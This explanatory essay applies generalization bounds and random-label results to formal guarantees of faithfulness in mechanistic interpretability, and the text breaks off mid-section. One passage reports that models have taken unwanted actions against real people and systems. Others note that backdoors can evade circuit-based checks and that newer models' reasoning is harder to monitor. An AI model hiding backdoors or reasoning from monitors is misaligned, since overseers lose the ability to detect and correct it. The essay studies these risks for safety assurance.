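# Lessons from deep learning generalization theory for interpretability guarantees

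## Generalization bounds and interpretability guarantees

Generalization theory, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how well a model trained on a finite set of examples performs on new ones. Its typical result is a generalization bound, a theorem that gives an upper limit on the model's error rate outside the training set. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger and more experimental field. Its researchers try to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what computation. Some of them have begun to prove theorems guaranteeing that a proposed explanation matches the network to within a stated tolerance.

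For deep neural networks, the classical generalization bounds on error came out above 100 percent. The theorems were correct but ruled nothing out, and theorists did not produce informative bounds until the late 2010s. Interpretability guarantees could have the same problem, because an explanation of a network, like a trained model, is chosen from a huge set of candidates after looking at data. Whether they do depends on what exactly each theorem bounds.

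### Error on fresh data

Suppose a classifier f sorts images into ten categories, and the images and their correct labels come from a fixed probability distribution D. The *true error* of f is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. We can't compute this directly because D is unknown, but we can compute the *measured error*, the fraction of the n available examples that f mislabels. The examples are *independent samples* if each is drawn from D without regard to the others, which would not be true of a thousand frames from one video.

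The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions the learner could have chosen, such as all the functions a given network can compute as its weights vary. The *generalization gap* is the difference between a model's error on new data from the same source and its error on its training data. A *vacuous bound* is a true bound that rules nothing out, such as an error rate of at most 300 percent. A bound can also be useless in practice without being vacuous. For example, a proof that a ten-way classifier's error is at most 95 percent rules out some error rates, but a classifier that guesses at random is wrong only 90 percent of the time.

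The basic tool for getting from measured to true error is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent quantities between 0 and 1 with the same expected value μ, and let Z̄ be their average. Then

P(μ − Z̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

For a classifier, Zᵢ is 1 if f gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise, so Z̄ is the measured error and μ the true one. Call the acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for the margin:

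ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the margin ε is 0.0122. A model with a measured error of 4 percent therefore has a true error of at most about 5.2 percent. The confidence level applies to the procedure, so someone who repeats it with new test sets will get a bound below the true error at most one time in twenty. The margin is 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 0.12 points with a million, and it does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

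This is a *held-out bound*, which uses only data that played no part in choosing the model. It is easy to compute and is the baseline that other bounds should improve on.

When errors are very rare, Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, and a direct calculation gives a tighter one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper on safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, however, a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million still has a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a failure, and 95 percent confidence supports a bound of only about three in a million. The paper also raises a more serious problem, which is that human drivers may become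 more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. The million miles would then have been driven under conditions that no longer hold.

### Why theorists wanted a bound from the training data

A bound that uses only the training data is much harder to get. Suppose a learner stores its training set in a lookup table and guesses at random on everything else. Its training error is zero, but on a ten-class problem its true error is about 90 percent. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the training error, because the learner built the table from the same examples used to test it. Deep networks also have the capacity to memorize, as researchers showed in 2016 by training standard image classifiers to fit randomly assigned labels.

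The usual repair is *uniform convergence*, a guarantee that measured and true error are close for every function in a set at once. If that holds for everything the learner could have chosen, it holds for whatever the learner did choose. When the hypothesis class H is finite, one can simply add up the failure probabilities. The chance that any of the |H| functions has a true error more than ε above its measured error is at most |H| exp(−2nε²), which gives a margin of

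ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The margin grows slowly with the size of the class because it depends only on the logarithm of that size. Picking the best of 1,000 functions on 10,000 examples raises the margin from 1.2 percentage points to about 2.2. But a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives a margin of nearly 1,500 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything. Much of generalization theory consists of far subtler ways to measure a class than counting bit patterns, but they face the same basic difficulty.

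Although 10,000 fresh images are enough to bound a network's error, theorists sought bounds from the training data because they wanted an explanation. The held-out bound works equally well for a good network and for the lookup table, and it doesn't explain why one has a low error and the other a high one. A bound from the training data has to include some property that separates them, such as small weights or a short description. If the bound is also tight, that property becomes a candidate for the reason deep learning works. Theorists also hoped for a practical benefit, since a held-out bound covers only the source that supplied the test data, while a theory might apply to others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous account of how deep networks generalize could allow "principled extrapolation" from tests on a limited domain to a broader one.

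### Circuits, ablations and replacement networks

Interpretability researchers also want to understand why neural networks generalize, but they start from the mechanisms inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines the field as the study of "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". It describes reverse engineering a network as breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal, which is the step where formal guarantees apply.

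Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The numbers a component outputs for a given input are called its activations.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. For example, someone might propose that 20 of a small model's 144 attention heads are solely responsible for completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. The standard check is *ablation*, which replaces the activity of the other 124 heads and tests whether the model still produces the right name. The replacement values can be zeros, averages over many inputs, or activations from another input picked at random,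 and a circuit can pass the test with one choice and fail it with another. Zeros in particular can push the later layers into a state that no ordinary input produces.

Heads and neurons turn out to be poor units of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers found that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature, and that attention heads do too. A *sparse autoencoder* is one answer to this. It is an extra network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few switched on at a time. In its simplest form it computes

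f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The squared term rewards an accurate reconstruction of x. The other term pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Researchers then look at which inputs switch a feature on and give it a label. By mid-2024 the method had reached models with billions of parameters, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

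A *transcoder* has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-describes a state. Both are *replacement networks*, which are more readable networks trained to stand in for part of the original, and neither is an exact copy. A circuit found among a transcoder's features is first a circuit of the transcoder, and how closely it corresponds to the original network depends on the size of the substitution error.

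*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A claim of faithfulness is definite only if it specifies how the match is measured and on which inputs. Let M be the network and C the explanation in runnable form, such as the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. The mismatch on an input x is a distance d(M(x), C(x)) between their outputs. This distance might be 1 when the two give different top answers and 0 when they agree, or it might be the difference in the probability they assign to the correct word.

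Low error on one quantity does not guarantee low error on another. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a text description, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, and they state that it does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. They also report that the texts grew more informative over training on three of Anthropic's Claude models. They were right to check their case studies with independent methods, because the reconstruction score alone would show only that the second copy can use the text, which a human might read quite differently.

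### Average, every input, and stability

The formal guarantees on offer for explanations come in three kinds, and papers do not always make plain which one they provide.

An explanation C is guaranteed to be **faithful on average over a distribution** D when, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of d(M(x), C(x)) over inputs from D is at most a given number. If d lies between 0 and 1 and the inputs are fresh, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the explanation just as it does to a classifier. A circuit that disagrees with its network on 3 percent of 10,000 fresh prompts disagrees on at most about 4.2 percent of all prompts from that source. If the researcher had used those same prompts to pick the best of 1,000 candidate circuits, the margin would be 2.2 points, as it was for models. Fresh test data is far easier to get here than in ordinary machine learning because the circuit is compared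 with the network's own outputs, so the prompts don't need correct labels.

The remaining 4.2 percent may be harmless errors or exactly the inputs that worry people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an attacker can give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. A circuit fitted to ordinary prompts could score almost perfectly on average yet contain no trace of the backdoor.

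**Faithfulness for every input in a region** requires d(M(x), C(x)) ≤ ε for all x in a set R, for example all images within a small distance of a given photograph. Sampling cannot establish this because there are too many inputs to check. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 image can go one step up, go one step down, or stay the same, there are already more than 10^374 images. The bound therefore has to be proved from the weights, and the proof does not cover inputs outside R. In practice, R may be so small that it contains almost none of the inputs the network receives in use.

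Interpretability methods use data to find their explanations, and a stability guarantee limits how much an explanation changes when someone swaps or resamples that data. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct, because a procedure that always returns the same wrong circuit is perfectly stable. But if two halves of a dataset lead to two circuits with little in common, at least one of them is not *the* mechanism, however well it scores. Barez and colleagues list a related instability among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, whose features differ from one random seed to the next.

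These theorems measure how closely an explanation matches a network, and an explanation can closely match a dangerous network. To draw a conclusion about safety, one has to show that the explanation has some good property and then transfer that property to the network, allowing for the faithfulness error. Suppose an analyst proves that the explanation C never outputs a certain harmful command, and C and the network M give different outputs on at most 4.2 percent of prompts. Then M outputs the command on at most 4.2 percent of prompts. For a service that handles a billion prompts a day, that permits up to 42 million harmful outputs daily. The bound is far from vacuous in the technical sense, but no safety engineer would accept it.

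### Who promised guarantees, and in what words

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the strongest promise. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that mathematical proof is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They aspire to use mechanistic interpretability to diagnose, improve, and guarantee trustworthiness. In their view, the field can guarantee it if its tools can convert the knowledge and algorithms a neural network has learned into verified code.

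Tegmark and Omohundro's plan begins with training a neural network. Neural networks are good at learning because their output varies smoothly with their weights, so training can follow a gradient instead of searching through all possible programs. That advantage is no longer needed once training is over. An AI-powered interpretability tool then extracts the learned algorithm as ordinary software, and another AI system finds a proof that the software meets a specification written by humans. The proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check; one existing proof checker takes about 300 lines of Python. The hardware runs only code that comes with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed system to be a neural network, because they consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification".

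Because the extracted code *replaces* the network, the safety proof applies to the code that actually runs, and a mismatch between the code and the original network reduces performance, not safety. Their claim that nobody should expect a performance hit does require a close match, and a faithfulness guarantee would be the natural way to support it. If the network stays in service and the code only describes it, the whole safety case depends on the code being faithful for every input an adversary might choose. The plan requires both machine proving and the extraction of complete algorithms from large networks. Machine proving has advanced enormously since 2023, but extraction has not kept up.

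Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, use *guaranteed safe AI* to mean a system with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier supplies a proof or a sound probability bound that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", though the world model should be readable. In their conclusion, they write that empirical testing and interpretability "do not provide the strong safety assurances that formal verification can".

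Interpretability does have supporting roles in the paper. One is to help distill learned algorithms into verifiable code, as in the 2023 plan. Another is in an alternative approach that extracts a readable policy from the network and proves things about it directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this approach will often be harder, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, though they call it an empirical question.

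The role for interpretability that is closest to generalization theory comes from a calculation in safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². With n = 1,000, that is at most one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability might allow similar reasoning inside a single network, by splitting it into parts. But the smaller bound depends on independence, which is unlikely for two parts of one network trained together on the same data. If both parts fail on the same inputs, the bound is still one in a thousand. To justify the smaller bound, a mechanistic explanation would have to establish that the parts fail independently, as well as what each part does.

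The same passage of the paper proposes a theory of generalization as another way to get stronger bounds than testing alone can give. It supports this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is fair as a statement of hope, but engineers had a theory that produced numbers of the right magnitude, and deep learning lacked one.

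### Where interpretability stands as assurance

Interpretability researchers have mostly promised less. In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that progress in the field "promises to provide greater assurance over AI system behavior", but that the field "still has considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals. They set a high standard for understanding a network, which included using knowledge of the mechanism to predict behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

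Since then, two leading industrial teams have moved away from complete understanding as their main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other colleagues, describes this as trying to solve problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, and measuring progress by empirical feedback. Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, and now prioritizes work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

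The reasons are largely about urgency. Models have taken unwanted actions against real people and systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Models are also becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. This is why there is interest in monitors that read a model's activations directly. Anthropic already runs some in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the same week, takes a similar view of monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood".

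Some researchers still pursue guarantees based on a network's internal mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center, for example, tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".

The shift to monitoring also changes which guarantee is relevant. A monitor is a classifier, and held-out data can be used to bound its error rate even if nobody understands how it works. The bound requires fresh examples of the kind the monitor will face in use, and examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 independent incidents that its designers had never used, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only about 83 percent on its detection rate, and that bound applies only to incidents from the same source as those hundred.

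## The random-label experiment and the failure of capacity bounds

Counting every possible setting of a million weights gave a margin of nearly 1,500 percentage points. The margin is this large partly because the count includes many settings that compute the same function, and many functions that give the same answers on the images at hand. Learning theorists therefore measure the capacity of a hypothesis class by what its functions do on a finite set of inputs. The two standard measures are VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

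### VC dimension

A yes-or-no classifier can label m inputs in 2^m possible ways. The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of these labelings that a class H of such classifiers can produce on any set of m inputs. H *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every labeling of them. The *VC dimension* of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. Lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways.

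To turn this into a bound, one would like to put the number of patterns where the finite-class formula had |H|. The obstacle is that the true error depends on infinitely many inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around it by imagining a second sample of n examples. If a function's measured error is far below its true error, its error on the second sample will probably be far above the measured error too, so it is enough to compare the two samples. Only 2n inputs now matter, and adding up the failure probabilities over their patterns gives

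P(some h in H has a gap above ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

When the VC dimension d is at most 2n, a result called Sauer's lemma limits Π(2n) to (2en/d)^d. Solving for the margin gives

ε = √( 8( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) / n ).

The VC dimension d has replaced ln|H|, up to a logarithm, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) accordingly describes it as the logarithm of a class's "intrinsic" size. The bound is informative only if d is far smaller than the number of examples, n. Once d reaches 2n, the class produces all 2^(2n) patterns on some set of 2n inputs, and the margin stays at about √(16 ln 2), or 333 percentage points, however much larger the network gets.

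A network with one layer of 512 hidden units that sorts 28 by 28 colour images into animals and vehicles has 1,205,249 weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers grows roughly as W·L·log W. Their explicit upper bound for this network is about 38 million. A low estimate is 1.2 million, because the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of weights, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. Both figures are far above 100,000, which is 2n for a training set of 50,000 images, so the bound on the error is 333 percent even if the network makes no mistakes on its training data. With the low estimate, it would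 take about 53 million images to bring the margin down to 100 points. Dziugaite and Roy note that even 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension considers the worst possible set of inputs, whereas (empirical) *Rademacher complexity* uses the inputs actually in the training set. Toss a fair coin for each training image xᵢ to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses. The complexity is the average agreement over all possible tosses:

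R̂(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

If h also outputs +1 or −1, the expression in the brackets is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when h matches half the tosses. A class with a single function has complexity 0, and a class that contains a match for every sequence of tosses has complexity 1. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, state the resulting bound for a general loss. For the error rate of a yes-or-no classifier, it becomes

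true error ≤ training error + R̂(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 50,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the last term is only 1.8 percentage points, so the bound's usefulness depends mainly on R̂(H). Computing R̂(H) exactly would mean finding the best network for every sequence of tosses, which is infeasible. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason for using an empirical substitute. But a rough lower estimate is easy to get by training the network on randomly assigned labels and counting how many it fits.

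### Training on labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on random labels. Most of their runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". They then trained each network with the same settings they had used for the true labels.

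Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, both convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The other two were plain multilayer perceptrons with 512 units in each hidden layer. Every network had at least 24 weights per training image. The error rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels, with regularization | Test error, true labels, without | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
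|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 10.95 | 14.25 | 0.00 | 90.22 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 18.78 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 46.65 | 47.61 | 0.00 | 89.52 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.61 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

Training errors on the true labels were also 0.2 percent or less. Training error was almost the same in every run, while test error ranged from 11 percent to the 90 percent expected from guessing. Fitting random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

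The same thing happened on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Inception V3, a larger network, learned 95.2 percent of the random labels without retuning, and its test accuracy was 0.11 percent, about chance level.

In other runs, Zhang and colleagues altered the images instead. They shuffled the pixels, either in the same way for every image or differently for each one, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error, and they fitted the individually shuffled images and the noise faster than they fitted random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are farther apart from one another than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels. They also randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly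 at every level of corruption, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as more labels were randomized. A single network can therefore memorize the false labels and still learn something from the true ones.

One possible reply was that *regularization*, which discourages a learner from overfitting, shrinks the class to a manageable size. Zhang and colleagues tested three common kinds: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. In the table, the regularized runs used weight decay, plus random cropping for the two convolutional networks. Turning both off lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for Inception and 5.2 points for AlexNet, and made almost no difference to the perceptrons. On ImageNet, accuracy fell 18 points, from 77.8 percent to 59.8 percent. That drop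 is substantial, but 59.8 percent accuracy in a thousand-way task still needs an explanation.

Regularization also did little to prevent memorization. With weight decay on, Inception and the three-layer perceptron still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label, and only AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91 percent of its random labels despite dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalization error.

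They also proved that memorizing n examples does not require many weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line at different points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ and gives hidden unit j a threshold just below xⱼ. The first input activates only unit 1, so that unit's output weight can be set to produce the first output. The second input activates units 1 and 2, so the second output weight can correct the error left by the first, and each later weight does the same for its own input. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table. The theorem needs a hidden layer of 50,000 units, however, so only the experiments show that networks of ordinary shape can memorize too, and that ordinary training finds the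 weights to do it.

### Why no measure of the class can help

In the earlier two-class problem of animals and vehicles, a function that gets a fraction e of the coin-toss labels wrong has an agreement with them of (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. Rademacher complexity is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest achievable error on random labels, averaged over the tosses. A training run that ends with zero error shows that the lowest error is zero for one sequence of tosses. Changing a single toss changes the best agreement by at most 2/n, so the best agreement for one sequence is probably close to the average. With 50,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the average is at least 0.989. Even with a perfect training score, the bound on the true error is between 100.7 and 101.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues worked with ten classes, but they expected the same behaviour with two.

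A better measure of capacity would not fix this. Suppose a formula takes the training images, the training error and the hypothesis class, and returns a valid upper bound on the true error however the images are labelled. When Inception trains on random labels, its training error is 0 and its true error is about 90 percent, so the formula must return at least 90 percent. When Inception trains on true labels, these three inputs are the same, so the formula must again return at least 90 percent, even though the network's test error is 14 percent. To separate the two networks, a bound has to use something that differs between them, such as the labels or the final weights. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter later showed that bounds can fail even when they take the training algorithm into account.

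A guarantee for explanations can fail in the same way if it depends only on the set of candidates. Suppose a researcher picks a circuit from all subsets of 144 attention heads and measures its faithfulness on the same 10,000 prompts used to find it. There are 2^144 candidates, and the finite-class formula gives a usable margin of 7.2 percentage points. If the researcher instead picks from all subsets of 32,000 connections between components, the margin is 105 points. That guarantee would be vacuous whether the circuit captured the real mechanism or merely fitted the prompts. Interpretability researchers run their own version of the random-label test by applying an explanation method to a network with random weights.

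### Bounds from weight norms and margins

The first fix for the capacity bounds was to base them on the size of the trained weights. Peter Bartlett had shown in the 1990s that for some networks the size of the weights matters more than their number, and in 2017 theorists extended this approach to modern deep networks.

These bounds also use the *margin*, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to explain why a bound based on raw margins would be invalid. The margin therefore has to be divided by some measure of how strongly the network amplifies its input. The *spectral norm* ‖A‖_σ of a weight matrix A is the largest factor by which it stretches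 any vector. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on how much a ReLU network can magnify a difference between two inputs.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) ).

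Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared input values, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. For a ReLU network, the *spectral complexity* R is

R = ( ∏ ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The Mᵢ are reference matrices fixed in advance, often zero, and the (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. The bound depends on the number of weights only through logarithms. The proof covers the infinite class with a finite grid of networks and applies a union bound to the grid. Rounding one layer to the grid causes a small error, which every later layer could magnify by its spectral norm, so the bound contains the product of these norms.

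Spectral complexity can distinguish a network that generalizes from one that memorizes, which a measure of the whole class cannot do. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after normalization the random-label margins were clearly smaller. The measure also correctly ranked MNIST as much easier than CIFAR-10, but it ranked CIFAR-100 with true labels, which has a hundred classes, as about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

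These bounds, however, gave even worse guarantees than the VC bound. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, evaluated several of them on VGG-19, a 19-layer network with 92.45 percent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each bound has a capacity term in place of d, so the margin is roughly the square root of capacity divided by the number of examples. The smallest earlier capacity term, from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's theorem, was about 10^15, even though Arora and colleagues left out the depth and logarithmic factors. With 50,000 images, the resulting error bound is above 14 million percent.

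These bounds are loose largely because they contain the product of the layers' spectral norms. If each of 19 layers had a spectral norm of 2, the product would be over 500,000, and the capacity term contains its square. A real network behaves far better than this worst case. When Arora and colleagues added noise 10 percent as large as the signal to one layer of VGG-19, its effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

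The norm bounds also had trouble predicting how test error changes with network width. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks of increasing width and found that test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, while the existing capacity measures rose. This was partly because the measures included the weights' random initial values. In wider networks, the initial weights have a larger total size, but training moves the weights a shorter distance from them. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore proved a bound for networks with one hidden layer that depends largely on this distance, and in their experiments the bound fell as width increased. They also proved a matching lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class, so the main term of their bound can't be improved without changing the class.

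Zhang and colleagues had already given a reason for caution about norms in a much simpler model. They fitted the MNIST training labels exactly with a kernel method, a linear model on transformed inputs, and got a test error of 1.2 percent. Better preprocessing halved the error to 0.6 percent but raised the norm of the solution from 220 to 390. A norm can correlate with generalization within one family of models and still be larger for the model that generalizes better in a comparison like this one.

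### Tight for the worst case

Defenders of classical theory reply that its bounds are correct and, for the worst possible data, fairly tight. A short calculation supports them. Suppose a class of networks shatters some set of 1.2 million images. Label each image permanently by a fair coin toss, and draw training examples uniformly from the set. A learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 4 percent of the images and can only guess on the rest, so its expected error is about 48 percent. Because the class shatters the set, it also contains a network that makes no errors. A learner that fits its training data perfectly would therefore have a generalization gap of about 48 points, and any bound that holds for all data must allow for a gap this large. The Rademacher bound of about 101 percent exceeds this gap by a factor of roughly two, and the VC bound by a factor of seven.

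*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) argues that the VC bound is optimal among bounds that ignore both the data and the algorithm, so such bounds are "fundamentally unable" to explain why overparametrized networks generalize. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says only that when the VC dimension exceeds the sample size, generalization should be impossible "at least for certain distributions".

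Random labels come close to the worst-case distribution that capacity bounds must cover, and on them the pessimistic bounds are roughly right. The bounds are of little use for ordinary photographs, where similar images tend to have the same label and a model can learn a lot from 50,000 examples about how to label the next one. Some theorists were unhappy with Zhang and colleagues' title because support vector machines and other older models could also have very high capacity and still generalize. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that long-standing bounds that favour compressible models already account for the results. Zhang and colleagues kept their title when they republished the paper in 2021, adding only the word "Still", and wrote that a full mathematical account "remains challenging".

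## Nagarajan and Kolter's case against uniform convergence

A bound can be far too large and still help to explain generalization if it rises and falls with the true error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that several norm bounds grew as the number of training examples increased, even though the error fell. They also constructed examples in which uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound no matter how a theorist restricts the hypothesis class.

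### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which in this case adjusted the weights after each image. They stopped training once the network scored the correct digit at least 10 above every other digit on 99 percent of the training images. As the number of training images n increased, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's spectral bound and a closely related bound rose at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error therefore falls to less than a third of its original value, while the bounds grow more than sixfold.

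Both bounds have √n in the denominator, so their numerators must grow faster than √n. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Measuring distance from the initial weights had improved the bounds' dependence on width, but it did not fix their dependence on training set size.

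Measuring distance from a point other than the initial weights would not have helped much. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on separate samples, the distance between the trained networks also grew with n, so no single reference point could stay close to both. The older VC bounds are large, but they shrink as 1/√n. The norm bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the problem depends partly on how the network is trained.

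### A training set with its noise reversed

To show that the fault could lie in uniform convergence itself, Nagarajan and Kolter used a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates x₁ and D noise coordinates x₂, where D is much larger than n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so the squared length of x₂ is close to 32. The classifier h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each training example, which gives

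w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise. The classifier classifies an input correctly when y·h(x) is positive. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to y·h(x) for every input, so the outcome depends on the noise. With D = 1,000n, the contributions are as follows.

| Input | Signal | Noise | y·h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
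| A fresh input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| A training input | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| A training input with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A fresh input's noise is unrelated to w₂, so it contributes little to the score, and the classifier gets only about 4 in 100,000 fresh inputs wrong. A training input's noise is one of the terms in w₂, so it adds its own squared length to the score. Reversing the sign of that noise subtracts the same amount instead.

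Let S be the training set, and let S′ be the same set with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the labels unchanged. The classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′. But S′ is exactly as likely as S to be drawn as a training set, because the Gaussian noise is symmetric.

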